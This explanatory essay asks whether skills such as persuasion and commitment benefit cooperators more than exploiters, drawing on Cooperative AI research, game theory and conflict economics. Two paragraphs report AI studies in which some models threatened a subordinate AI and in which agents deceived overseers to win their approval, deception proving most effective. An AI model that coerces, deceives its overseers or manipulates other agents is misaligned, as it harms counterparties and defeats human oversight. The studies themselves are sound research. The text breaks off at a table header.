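# Does cooperative skill pay cooperators more than exploiters? The positive-sum argument and its limits

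## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Some skills, such as understanding what others want and making credible promises, can be used both to cooperate and to exploit. A car dealer who reads customers well can find them the right car or talk them into the wrong one. According to the positive-sum argument, spreading such skills still favours the people, organisations or machines that cooperate, because cooperation creates value while exploitation only takes what its victims already have.

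The argument draws on the economics of trade and theft and on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Its present form comes from Cooperative AI, a research field that took shape around 2020 and studies how AI systems and the people who use them can make each other better off. Researchers in the field want machines that can bargain, explain themselves and keep agreements, so they want to know whether those abilities will benefit swindlers and extortionists more than honest parties.

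### A sale, a swindle and the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ana owns a bicycle that she values at 60 euros, and Ben would pay up to 100 for it. If Ben buys it for 80, each of them comes out 20 euros ahead. Their combined gain of 40 euros is the joint surplus, which is the value that parties create by dealing with each other, beyond what they would have had apart. Nobody lost anything to supply it, because it came from moving the bicycle to the person who values it more.

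The price is a transfer, which moves value from one person to the other without changing the total. At a price of 90, Ana would have gained 30 and Ben 10, and the surplus would still have been 40. The decision to trade is positive-sum, meaning that both can end up better off together. Haggling over a price between 60 and 100 is zero-sum, since every euro Ana gains is a euro Ben loses. Most real dealings, like this sale, have both positive-sum and zero-sum parts.

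If Ana instead takes Ben's 80 euros and keeps the bicycle, she gains 80 euros at his expense and there is no surplus. An exploiter is an agent that gains mainly in this way, through theft, deceit, threats or broken agreements, while a cooperator gains mainly by sharing in joint surplus. If Ana also spends 10 euros on forged papers for the bicycle, those 10 euros are deadweight loss, value that nobody in the deal receives.

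The positive-sum argument is about how much an added skill is worth to people who make a living by cooperating and to those who make it by exploiting others. This doesn't mean that honesty pays more in every encounter, since Ana made 80 by cheating and would have made only 20 by selling.

Game theorists condense the temptation to cheat into a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect, that is, to let the other down. With the customary numbers, the payoffs are these:

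| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 0, Ben 5 |
| Ana defects | Ana 5, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

Each payoff has a letter. T, the temptation payoff, is the 5 that a player gets by betraying a partner who cooperates. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 3. P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1, and S, the "sucker's payoff" of the betrayed partner, is 0. Ana scores more by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. Ben faces the same choice, so if both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each instead of 3. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this dilemma. Theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns betraying each other.

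Mutual cooperation yields the two players 6 points in total, a one-sided betrayal 5, and mutual defection 2. If Ana switches from cooperating to betraying while Ben cooperates, she gains 2 points and he loses 3. The betrayal therefore transfers 2 points from Ben to Ana and destroys 1, which is a deadweight loss.

The argument looks weaker when the payoffs are compared with mutual defection, where each player gets 1 point. If that point is what each would have had apart, mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 2, while a successful betrayer gains 4. Only 1 of those 4 points comes out of what the victim would have had anyway. The other 3 are new value that exists because the victim cooperated. Exploiters can take new value as well as existing wealth, so a victim's exploitable holdings, meaning everything an exploiter could take, have to include future income along with present wealth.

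The game is useful for thinking but predicts behavior poorly. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a post from the Cooperative AI Foundation, the field's main charitable funder, cautions that cooperation in experiments like this is not a firm basis for expecting AI systems to cooperate in general.

### The argument in premises

Call an ability a cooperative skill if it helps agents find, agree on and carry out mutually beneficial arrangements, whatever else they can do with it. The positive-sum argument then runs:

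1. A cooperative skill enlarges the joint surplus that agents create when they use it to deal with each other.
2. An exploiter who uses the same skill creates nothing with it. The skill only helps to transfer value from a victim.
3. The victim's exploitable holdings set a ceiling on that transfer.
4. Therefore, when the skill spreads, cooperators gain more from it than exploiters do.

Suppose Ana learns to describe her goods precisely, and so finds a buyer for the bicycle who fits its frame perfectly and would pay 120 euros. The surplus grows from 40 to 60 euros. The same skill would make a fraudulent listing more convincing, but if Ben has only 100 euros, a swindler who used to get 80 out of him can now get at most 100. After that Ben has no money left to take, while honest traders can come back next week with another bicycle.

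As it stands, though, the conclusion does not follow from the premises. They guarantee that surplus grows and that theft has a ceiling, but they don't specify who keeps the surplus or how high the ceiling is. If a skill adds 20 euros to the surplus from a sale but exposes 500 euros of the buyer's savings to fraud, premises 1 to 3 are all true and the exploiter still gains more. The argument needs further conditions on how much of the new surplus its creators can keep and how much the exploiters' victims have to lose.

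### Where it comes from

The closest thing to a founding text is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey written for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It urged AI researchers to treat cooperation as a subject in its own right. Allan Dafoe then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and most of the other contributors worked at the AI company DeepMind. The survey defined the field by its aim of helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It sorted the necessary abilities into four groups: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems.

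Most of the survey is a case for developing those abilities, but its fifth section covers what could go wrong. People who cooperate better may do so at the expense of outsiders, as when bidders at an auction collude on prices or criminals use reputation systems on the dark web to find reliable partners. The abilities also help with coercion, which the survey defines as getting something from another through threats or force. Someone who understands what others need also knows where they are vulnerable. Someone who can get others to believe them, and can tell honest messages from dishonest ones, has most of the skills needed to lie. Commitment makes both promises and threats more credible. The cooperative and coercive uses can be hard to separate even in principle, because cooperation often rests on punishment. A contract, for example, works by letting each party expose itself to penalties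 for breaking it.

Dafoe and colleagues counter this list of worries with the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". It holds that large increases in cooperative competence, if many parties share in them, tend on balance to raise welfare broadly. The paper offers this as a baseline for research and supports it with two theoretical arguments and one from history.

One theoretical argument appeals to direct effects. Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, so any harm to outsiders is a side effect. The argument's proponents find it plausible that when competence spreads widely, the direct benefits will often outweigh the side effects. They add that this depends on the social context and the kind of competence, and they call the matter an important open question. Successful cooperation does help the cooperators by definition, but the definition doesn't ensure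 that people who acquire the underlying skill will use it to cooperate.

The other theoretical argument is that when everyone improves, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Two chess players who both train hard end up about where they started relative to each other, but a good negotiator does better with another good negotiator, so cooperative gains may even multiply. This gives agents a reason to teach each other cooperative skills but not coercive ones. Dafoe and colleagues think the argument is strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive coercion, they rely instead on deterrence, noting that states with nuclear weapons have greatly moderated their aggression against each other. The chess comparison assumes that both sides train, and whether coercive gains cancel among agents with mostly opposed interests is an empirical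 question.

The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. In biology, single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, individuals to colonies, and primates to human society. In culture, tribes gave way to cities, then to territorial states, and then to larger, more cohesive states and globalisation. But the same paper says a page earlier that competition between groups plausibly drove all of these transitions, so they are awkward evidence for the success of cooperation alone.

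### Total welfare and who gains more

The hypothesis of Dafoe and colleagues is easy to confuse with the positive-sum argument, but either can be true without the other. The hypothesis is about social gain, the effect of a skill on everyone's total welfare, while the positive-sum argument is about relative gain, which compares what the skill adds for cooperators with what it adds for exploiters.

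Suppose everyone becomes more persuasive in a town of traders and a few swindlers. The traders create 100 more in surplus than before, and the swindlers take 60 of that increase. The hypothesis holds, because the town is 100 richer and even the traders are 40 better off. But the positive-sum argument fails, because the swindlers gained more than the traders in total, and far more per person since there are few of them.

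In another version of the story, the traders see the danger and spend so much on checking each other's claims that they end up 10 worse off than before anyone learned to persuade. The swindlers lose 50 because their old tricks no longer work. The cooperators have done better than the exploiters, but the town as a whole is 60 poorer.

Dafoe and colleagues give three arguments. The one from direct effects concerns only the total, since it adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. The cancellation argument also bears on who gains. If coercive gains did cancel out, exploiters as a group would get nothing from the skill, so cooperators would almost automatically gain more. Only the historical argument compares how cooperators and parasites fared.

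Relative gain can also affect the total later on, so a favourable total at one moment may be a poor guide to future totals. If people imitate whatever pays, and persuasion enriches swindlers faster than traders, the share of swindlers in a town will soon grow and the surplus that both groups live on will shrink.

### Choosing which skills to build first

Researchers want an answer because it would help them decide what to work on. If every cooperative skill favoured cooperators, they could advance all of them and worry little about misuse. If only some do, it makes sense to develop those early and hold back on the rest. This approach is called differential technology development. A common example, used in the *Back-fire Risks* unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, is that the number of road deaths depends partly on whether seat belts arrive before or after fast cars.

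Dafoe and colleagues suggested some candidates for early development, mostly as questions. They thought it plausible that cheap talk favours cooperation. Cheap talk is communication that takes no resources to send and binds nobody, such as saying "I will be there at six". An agent that finds itself worse off for listening can stop, so they reasoned that such a channel should survive only where it helps. They also named devices that help honest disclosure more than deceit, such as trusted mediators, reputation systems, norms against lying, and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed.

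On commitment, they asked whether many-sided mechanisms, such as legal contracts, might favour cooperation more than one-sided ones. They might, because a contract needs the consent of every party, and people seldom agree to be exploited. A one-sided threat, such as a racketeer's vow to burn down a shop unless the owner pays, needs nobody else's consent. But a contract protects only the people who sign it. A price-fixing agreement, for example, is a contract between sellers that raises prices for customers who never agreed to it.

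According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the survey led to the creation of a 15-million-dollar foundation for work on these problems. This is the Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity behind the course. The foundation is funded by a commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures, and its trustees include Dafoe and Jesse Clifton. Clifton came to the subject through research on possible causes of conflict between AI systems.

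In a March 2022 seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's series *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Clifton and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student in London, argued that skills central to cooperation can lower social welfare, and that the ability to commit to peaceful agreements can also make coercive commitments easier. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the target has reason to suspect a bluff unless the threatener can bind itself to follow through. By that reasoning, even research that only explains how commitments work could make threats more effective, and so more common. Clifton and Martin concluded that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly raise social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use, meaning useful for harm as well as good. They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence, and presented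 early work on how to define and measure it.

The Foundation adopted the idea, and as of 2026 its mission statement still commits it to differential progress. It aims to prioritize capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments over those that also serve deception, manipulation or the disempowerment of other agents. Because the criterion is social gain, a skill that made everyone better off but benefited exploiters most could meet it, at least until harmful side effects outweighed the gains.

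How to apply the policy is much less settled. The course unit covers commitment, punishment and theory of mind (the capacity to work out what others think and feel), and concludes that essentially every capability that gives influence over others is dual-use. It also covers commitment races, in which each party hurries to bind itself first because whoever does so can leave the rest to adapt. The Cooperative AI Foundation tells students that it is not yet clear what differential development would mean in this field. In practice, researchers weigh the risks project by project and ask safety-minded colleagues for advice before publishing something doubtful. This is sensible, but it falls well short of the ranking of skills hoped for in the survey.

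The Cooperative AI Foundation's requests for research suggest that it is not sure of the positive-sum argument. *Research Grants 2025*, its call for proposals that year, gives especially high priority to understanding and evaluating what AI systems can do that bears on cooperation, and what they tend to do. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which describes the first of these areas, invites studies of how far differential development is possible and whether particular capabilities help or harm cooperation on balance. It also favors metrics that can distinguish desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones.

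For 2025 and 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, for a project called "AI Coercive Capabilities: Concepts and Measurements". Hatz was to develop practical ways of measuring coercive capabilities and to model the risks at different levels of capability. The stated reason is a dual-use problem: strong coercive capabilities could cause large-scale harm through misuse, but some of their ingredients, such as credible commitment, are essential for cooperation. Earlier grants had also supported work on measurement. One of 450,000 dollars, which the foundation lists for 2023 to 2025, funded a test environment covering negotiation, deception and the modelling of other agents in conversation.

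By mid-2026 the emphasis had moved from single skills to whole populations of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) names four priorities: realistic testbeds, the science of agent networks, stronger infrastructure, and methods of oversight. Infrastructure here means the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents rely on when they deal with strangers. The full call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, cites as one inspiration a plan for systems that let agents make contracts securely and without intermediaries. Dafoe and colleagues had already listed reputation and contracts in 2020, but researchers now look for the bias towards cooperation more in the surroundings that agents share than in the agents' own skills.

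Dafoe and colleagues asked whether researchers could build test environments for AI systems' disposition to coerce, and *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* presents one, called Manager Coercion Bench. In it, an AI manager faces a subordinate AI that refuses a task. Anthropic's models neither escalated to threats nor reported false success, while every model from other developers escalated to threats. Casting the two AIs as manager and subordinate instead of peers led those other models to coerce at high levels, but it also made models more likely to suspect a test. This is evidence of how inclined models are to coerce, which varies by developer, but not of whether coercion benefits the coercer.

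Hatz and members of the Foundation's staff have results on this. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to sway other agents by persuading them with arguments and framings, deceiving them with false information, or coercing them with threats and penalties. When the target was an overseer whose approval the agent needed, all three methods raised approval rates overall, and deception raised them most.

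A further test is closer to the bicycle sale. Two agents, each acting for a different user, had to agree on a meeting time. The influencing agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no meeting. When it negotiated fairly, it got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs. Coercion raised that to 53.5%, but 44.7% of the coercive runs ended with no deal. (Those runs had a lower message limit, so the share without a deal may be somewhat inflated.) With persuasion, the agent got its preferred slot in 36.3% of runs, and 34.9% ended with no deal. Most of the failures involved one target model, which tended to offer a compromise that the influencing agent refused. For both coercion and persuasion, the failed negotiations largely cancelled the gains and left both users worse off.

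Deception had no such drawback. It secured the preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended without a deal. The deceiver's average score rose by nearly 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The finding on threats supports the positive-sum argument, because a partner who will not yield can leave the bully with nothing. The finding on lies weakens the hope that cheap talk favours cooperation, because the target could have ignored what it heard and mostly did not. However, each run was a single negotiation, so the target had no past dealings from which to learn distrust, and the case for cheap talk relies on that learning. Smith and colleagues also scored only the influencing agent's result, and did not give any pair of agents better communication for their common benefit. Their figures therefore measure what an exploiter can gain from these skills, but not what cooperators can.

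## Under what conditions do cooperators gain more than exploiters?

Comparing a skill's value to cooperators and exploiters requires a model in which both kinds of agent meet. The model below is a simple illustration, not a forecast, and uses invented numbers to show which quantities determine who gains more.

### A market with a few swindlers

Suppose a share x of the traders in a market are exploiters and the rest are cooperators. Traders meet in random pairs. Two cooperators create a surplus S and split it equally. When an exploiter meets a cooperator, the cooperator loses L. A fraction d of that loss goes to waste, as when a thief breaks a car window to reach a radio, and the exploiter gets the rest. Two exploiters get nothing from each other.

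A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability 1 − x and an exploiter with probability x. The average payoffs per meeting are therefore:

Cooperator: (1 − x)S/2 − xL

Exploiter: (1 − x)(1 − d)L

Now everyone in the market acquires a skill that changes S by ΔS and L by ΔL, while x and d stay as they were. The cooperator's average changes by (1 − x)ΔS/2 − xΔL and the exploiter's by (1 − x)(1 − d)ΔL. Requiring the cooperator's change to be the larger one, and dividing by 1 − x, gives the condition:

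ΔS/2 > [(1 − d) + x/(1 − x)] ΔL

The left side is what the skill adds to one honest party's half of a deal. The increase in L counts twice on the right side because it helps exploiters and hurts cooperators. The term (1 − d)ΔL is the extra amount an exploiter gains from each victim after waste. The other term is the victims' extra loss, weighted by x/(1 − x), the number of exploiters per cooperator. If one trader in ten is an exploiter, this weight is 0.11. If half the traders are exploiters, it is 1, and without waste the honest party's half of a deal has to grow by more than twice the increase in L for cooperators to gain more than exploiters.

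Let x be 0.1 and d be 0, and suppose that better descriptions of goods raise S from 10 euros to 14. If L stays at 3, the average cooperator's payoff rises by 1.8, from 4.2 to 6.0, and exploiters gain nothing. But better descriptions may also make for better frauds. If L rises from 3 to 5, cooperators gain 1.6 and exploiters 1.8. Exploiters gain more even though the surplus from an honest deal grew by 4 and the loss from a dishonest one by only 2, because two cooperators share the 4, an exploiter keeps the whole 2, and cooperators lose more when they are cheated.

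Waste can put cooperators ahead again. If 30% of every loss is destroyed, both before and after the skill spreads, the same rise in L gives exploiters only 1.26, while cooperators still gain 1.6. But victims lose no less than before, and the waste makes the market as a whole poorer.

### The secure share

When L stayed at 3, the most an exploiter could take stayed fixed while the surplus grew, as the positive-sum argument assumes. But if the limit is whatever victims own, it rises as they get richer. When L rose from 3 to 5, each cooperator's half of a deal also grew by 2, so exploiters could take everything the skill had added to a victim's half.

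The result therefore depends on the secure share, s, which is the part of a newly created surplus that its creators can keep exploiters from taking. If an exploiter can reach only the unprotected part of what the skill adds to one victim's half of one deal, then ΔL = (1 − s)ΔS/2. Assuming no waste, the condition then simplifies to s > x. If one in ten people in the market is a swindler (x = 0.1), cooperators gain more when they can protect more than a tenth of the new surplus. This condition is easy to meet, but it rests on assumptions that are about as favorable to the positive-sum argument as possible.

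Cooperators find it much harder to gain more than exploiters when one fraud or theft can reach the proceeds of many deals. A burglar who finds a week's takings in the till gets more than the profit on one sale, and someone who steals the password to a savings account may get years of savings. If a single encounter puts at risk the surplus that the skill has added to ten deals, cooperators have to protect more than 91% of that surplus to gain more than exploiters.

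A skill may also make existing wealth easier to take. A buyer whose savings the skill exposes to fraud could keep all of the new surplus and still lose far more than the skill brought in. The share of the surplus that cooperators can protect determines whether they gain more than exploiters only if the skill leaves their existing wealth no more exposed than before.

### Four meanings of "gains more"

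The condition above compares one average cooperator with one average exploiter. People who say that a skill "favours cooperators" may instead mean that cooperators gain more as a group, that their share of the population will grow, or that total welfare rises. The table shows four changes in a market of 90 cooperators and 10 exploiters, with waste only in the last row.

| Change | Gain per cooperator | Gain per exploiter | Payoffs afterwards (cooperator; exploiter) | Gain for all 100 traders |
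|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe surplus: S from 10 to 14, L stays at 3 | 1.8 | 0 | 6.0; 2.7 | 162 |
| Exposed surplus: S from 10 to 14, L from 3 to 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.8; 4.5 | 162 |
| Lucrative theft: S from 10 to 14, L stays at 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 5.5; 7.2 | 162 |
| Wasteful theft: S stays at 10, L stays at 3, d from 0 to 0.3 | 0 | −0.81 | 4.2; 1.89 | −8.1 |

With an exposed surplus, each exploiter gains more than each cooperator, but the cooperators gain more as a group, 144 against 18, because there are nine times as many of them. The reverse can happen when exploiters are in the majority. If 60 of the 100 traders were exploiters, and the skill raised S by 4 and L by 0.7, each cooperator would gain 0.38 and each exploiter 0.28, but the exploiters would gain more as a group, 16.8 against 15.2.

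If traders can change roles and tend to copy whoever earns more, each role's share of the population depends on its total payoff, not on how much of that payoff came from the new skill. Where theft is lucrative, the skill brings cooperators 1.8 each and exploiters nothing, but exploiters still earn 7.2 against 5.5, so traders have reason to turn to theft. Where the surplus is exposed, exploiters gain more from the skill but still earn less than cooperators, so traders still have reason to cooperate, although the cooperators' lead shrinks from 1.5 to 1.3.

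Total welfare rises by 162 in each of the first three rows, because transfers between participants cancel out in the total. A test of social welfare, like the Cooperative AI Foundation's, therefore gives the same result for all three markets. Comparing cooperators with exploiters can instead miss a loss in total welfare. Under wasteful theft, cooperators do better than exploiters because they lose nothing while exploiters lose 0.81 each, but the market as a whole loses 8.1.

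The per-agent test is the strictest guide in the common case where a skill does not lower L or change d. Exploiters cannot lose from such a skill, so whenever cooperators gain more than exploiters, total welfare among the traders must rise. That total excludes people outside the market, such as the customers of a price-fixing ring.

### When people choose how much to take

This illustration takes as given who cooperates, who exploits, and the value of L. Economists who study conflict instead let each party choose how much effort to put into producing and how much into taking. Jack Hirshleifer published a model of this kind in 1988, and Stergios Skaperdas published a related one in 1992.

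In *To Prey or Not to Prey?*, Wittenberg describes four parts of these models. Each party divides its resources between production and claiming. Everything the parties produce goes into one pool. A rule turns their claiming efforts into shares of the pool, and each party receives its share as income. Wittenberg calls the result a continuous prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can choose any degree of cooperation from 0 to 100%. Claiming covers anything people do to establish that something is theirs, including filing lawsuits and registering land or patents, so it need not be dishonest.

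Under the usual sharing rule, a party that puts effort G₁ into claiming, against a rival's G₂, gets a share G₁ᵐ/(G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ) of the pool. The exponent m measures how decisive claiming is. The parties split the pool equally if m is 0, regardless of effort, while whoever claims harder gets nearly everything if m is very large. Wittenberg suggests that more sophisticated weapons raise m, and that a strong belief in equality, or difficulty in storing and moving wealth, lowers it.

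*Economics of Conflict*, a survey of this literature by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), shows that two equal parties each put a fraction m/(m + 1) of their resources into claiming. Suppose two farmers each have 12 hours of labour and can grow one sack of grain an hour. If m is 1, each spends 6 hours on fences, guards and lawsuits, grows 6 sacks, and ends up with 6. Neither has taken anything from the other on balance, but half the possible harvest is lost. A comparison of cooperators with exploiters would find no difference here, because both farmers split their time equally between producing and claiming.

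The farmers cannot just agree to stop making claims, because under this sharing rule, if one makes none, the other can take almost the whole harvest with little effort. This problem arises partly from the rule itself. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that even people who meet only once need not end up in conflict, although one side may dominate the other when they cooperate.

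Wittenberg also distinguishes individual losses from social losses, which parallels the distinction between relative and social gain. Let m be 0.5, and give one farm 9 hours of labour and its neighbour 3. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own effort, each spends 2 hours on claiming. The farms grow 7 sacks and 1 sack, and each takes home 4. The richer farm loses 3 of its 7 sacks, or 43%, all of which go to the neighbour. Together the farms could have grown 12 sacks, so society loses 4, or a third, and nobody receives them. If the farms had 6 hours each, the transfer would disappear but the social loss would still be a third.

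Hirshleifer called the success of the poorer side the paradox of power. In *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith argue that poorer contenders have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting, and that the richer side pulls ahead only when conflict is decisive enough. In the simple market model, exploiters can't choose how much effort to put into taking. If people can choose their effort, the amount taken depends on what else they could have done with their time.

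### What a new skill changes

In these models, the effect of a skill depends on which of the numbers it changes. Suppose both farmers learn to grow four sacks an hour instead of one, with m at 1. An hour of growing and an hour of claiming both bring in four times as much grain as before, so each farmer still spends 6 hours on claiming and takes home 24 sacks instead of 6. Wittenberg proves that claiming effort does not depend on the general level of productivity, so when a purely productive skill spreads evenly, everyone's income rises in proportion.

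If both farmers instead become twice as effective at claiming, for example by hiring equally good lawyers, neither their effort nor their shares change in Wittenberg's model. This is the cancellation that Dafoe and colleagues expected when coercive skill spreads to everyone.

But a skill may also make claiming more decisive, so that a small lead in effort wins more of the pool. This raises m, and when both sides gain the skill equally, their shares stay the same but both spend more time on claiming. If m goes from 0.5 to 1, two equal farmers each spend 6 hours on claiming instead of 4 and take home 6 sacks instead of 8. The chess comparison leaves out this extra time, which for chess players is the additional hours both spend training. However, Wittenberg calculates that when one side already gets more than about 3.6 times as much as the other, more decisive claiming leads the dominant side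 to produce more, because it can keep what it makes.

A dual-use skill might raise both productivity and m. For equal parties, income is productivity times resources divided by m + 1. If a skill raises m from 0.5 to 1, productivity must rise by a third to keep the farmers' incomes the same. If it rises by less, both farmers lose, even though neither exploits the other on balance.

Much also depends on who acquires the skill. Suppose, again with m at 1, that only one farmer learns to grow four sacks an hour. That farmer now gives up four sacks for each hour spent claiming, while the neighbour gives up one. So the skilled farmer cuts back to 5 hours of claiming and grows 28 sacks, and the neighbour goes up to 10 hours and grows 2. The sharing rule gives the skilled farmer a third of the 30 sacks, so that farmer's share rises from 6 sacks to 10 and the neighbour's rises from 6 to 20.

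Total output has risen from 12 sacks to 30, and both farmers are better off, but most of the gain has gone to the one who mainly takes. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that the inverse relation between productivity and power holds for a wide class of symmetric sharing rules and production methods. They connect it with the long periods of history when kings, knights and warriors lived better than the people who fed them. This relation weakens the positive-sum argument wherever property is insecure and a productive skill reaches some parties but not others. Dafoe and colleagues made their hypothesis conditional on broadly shared gains, and that condition matters a great deal in such cases.

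### A secure share that people produce themselves

The published model most similar to the market model is in Gonzalez's *The use of coercion in society*. In it, people divide their time between producing, guarding their own output and raiding other people's. The model works the same way whether each person faces the average of everyone else or meets one other person at random. The fraction of output that a producer keeps is a secure share, but in this model everyone's choices determine it.

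In the simplest version of the model, the fraction of their output that producers keep depends on how effective guarding is compared with raiding. If an hour of each is equally effective, producers keep half of what they make, spend half their time working, and split the rest equally between guarding and raiding. If guarding is three times as effective, they keep 75% and work two-thirds of the time. If it is nine times as effective, they keep 90% and work five-sixths of the time. These figures assume constant proportional returns to guarding and raiding, the equivalent of m = 1. Higher productivity doesn't change the fraction of output they keep or the fraction of time they work, because it raises the rewards of working, guarding and raiding alike.

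In a two-sector version of Gonzalez's model, predators can choose where to operate, and they crowd into the more productive sector. The larger that sector's productivity lead, the smaller the fraction of output its producers keep. A skill that makes one sector more productive can therefore reduce the fraction its producers keep, even if the skill doesn't help predators steal.

In the market model, destroying 30% of every loss was enough to make cooperators gain more than exploiters again. Waste has a different effect when people choose how much effort to put into claiming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider open fighting that destroys a fixed fraction of the whole harvest. The destruction reduces the benefit of claiming and the value of the production given up for it by the same proportion, so it does not discourage anyone from arming. With m at 1 and 30% of the harvest destroyed, the two farmers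 would each still spend 6 hours on claiming, and each could expect 4.2 sacks instead of 6. They have good reason to settle and avoid the destruction, but if they expect to divide the harvest according to their strength, they arm just as heavily for the negotiation.

Low security can even keep a skill from spreading. *Insecure Property and Technological Backwardness* (Gonzalez, 2005) argues that when property is insecure enough, people leave better technologies unused, although they cost nothing, because they expect conflict over the proceeds. This can happen even if little is actually stolen. In a related two-country model, in *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion*, the leader may refuse to share a general-purpose technology, and the laggard may not want one that is useful in only one sector. The positive-sum argument assumes that the skill has already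 spread, but in this model the fear of losing out relative to the other country can prevent that.

These models are more useful for tracing incentives than for predicting amounts. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of the sharing rules in 2006, so the value of m in any real conflict was unknown. The basic versions also just add up what each party produces alone. The farmers have nothing to gain from trading with each other, so the models leave out the joint surplus on which the positive-sum argument rests. Some results weaken when the parties' work is complementary. For instance, poorer farmers no longer necessarily catch up completely with richer ones.

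## Does exploitation only move value, and do victims' holdings limit it?

The positive-sum argument assumes that exploiters only move value from one person to another, and that they can't take more than their victims have. Both are empirical claims about theft, fraud and conquest, and economists have collected a good deal of evidence on them.

### What theft costs beyond the loot

Economists used to treat transfers, such as the extra money a monopolist gets by overcharging its customers, as no loss to society as a whole. The only loss they counted was the value of the sales that the high price prevented, and this looked tiny. Gordon Tullock, an economist who helped change this view, recalls in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) two studies that estimated the loss from monopoly at 0.07% of American national product in 1929 and 0.01% in 1954.

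Tullock disputed this way of counting in 1967, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. People who see a chance of a transfer spend money and effort to get it, and those who would have to pay also spend to prevent it. If a firm could earn a monopoly profit of 100 dollars by spending 99 dollars to drive out its rivals, it would do so to gain 1 dollar. The 99 dollars would pay for work and materials that could have made something useful.

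In theft, for example, the thief spends money on a crowbar and the owner spends money on a lock. Economists now call such spending rent-seeking, a term that Anne Krueger introduced in 1974 for efforts to obtain special privileges from government. Some of the spending is only a transfer. A bribe for an import licence moves money to an official without using anything up, although people may then waste years competing for that official's job.

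Usher's *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency* (1987) divides the social cost of theft into four parts: the work the thief could have done instead, the work victims put into defence, whatever the theft destroys, and deadweight loss. Economics textbooks use "deadweight loss" more narrowly, usually for the value of things people no longer make or buy.

Suppose a thief smashes a car window to steal a radio worth 100 euros. The thief gives up 30 in wages that evening, for a net gain of 70. The driver loses 320, made up of the radio, 200 for the window and 20 already spent on an alarm that didn't help. Together they are 250 euros worse off, even if the thief enjoys the radio as much as the driver did. Other drivers may decide not to buy a radio, and they lose something too.

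Competition among thieves can reduce their gains further. Econlib, an online economics library, describes dishwashers who switch to theft while it pays better, until the next one would do about equally well at either. For the last one to switch, the loot only makes up for the time and effort of stealing, so there is no net gain to offset the victim's loss. If a new trick for opening locks spreads, thieves earn more at first, but then more dishwashers join them and compete for the same houses. In the end the trick may bring the typical thief almost nothing extra, while the town has more burglaries and less dishwashing gets done. Unusually talented thieves can still gain a lot.

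### Spam

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that unwanted commercial email cost American firms and consumers almost 20 billion dollars a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about 200 million dollars a year worldwide. Others therefore lost about 100 dollars for every dollar that the spammers and merchants received.

The revenue figure relies on the work of computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' operations and monitored their business. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a commentary by a discussant of the paper, explains that the cost figure combines the cost to users of messages that get past their filters with the cost of technology. Rao and Reiley add that the damage would have been much greater if firms had not invested in blocking spam.

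The ratio is rough because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue and leaves out the spammers' own expenses, so the full cost per dollar of profit was probably higher. But some buyers wanted what the merchants sold, and what they paid was not a loss to them. Digitopoly puts the spammers' benefits at about 300 million dollars a year, and at that figure others would still have lost about 67 dollars for each dollar gained.

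Most people who lost time to spam never bought anything from a spammer. Spammers could earn no more than their few buyers had to spend, but the damage they caused depended on how many messages arrived and how long it took to filter and delete them.

Waste on this scale is good evidence that exploiters gain little, but they may still do a lot of harm. The waste can even make the conditions for the positive-sum argument harder to meet. In the simple market model, waste helped cooperators earn more than exploiters because it reduced what exploiters gained from a given loss. With spam, the waste adds to the loss from what spammers take, and honest users bear it.

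Suppose spammers earn $0.2 billion from a new messaging service. If that money is purely a transfer from honest users, those users gain more than the spammers when the service is worth more than $0.4 billion to them before spam losses. If spam costs them $20 billion in all, the service has to be worth more than $20.2 billion. Email is surely worth that much, but a minor feature that mainly helps people send bulk messages might not be.

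### Insecurity across whole economies

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, make a similar comparison for whole economies. They define conflict as any dealing in which parties spend resources against each other, including wars, crime, lawsuits and lobbying. They compare its costs with those of the distortions taught in economics courses, such as the work people don't do because tax takes part of their pay.

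| Source of the loss | Estimate | Basis |
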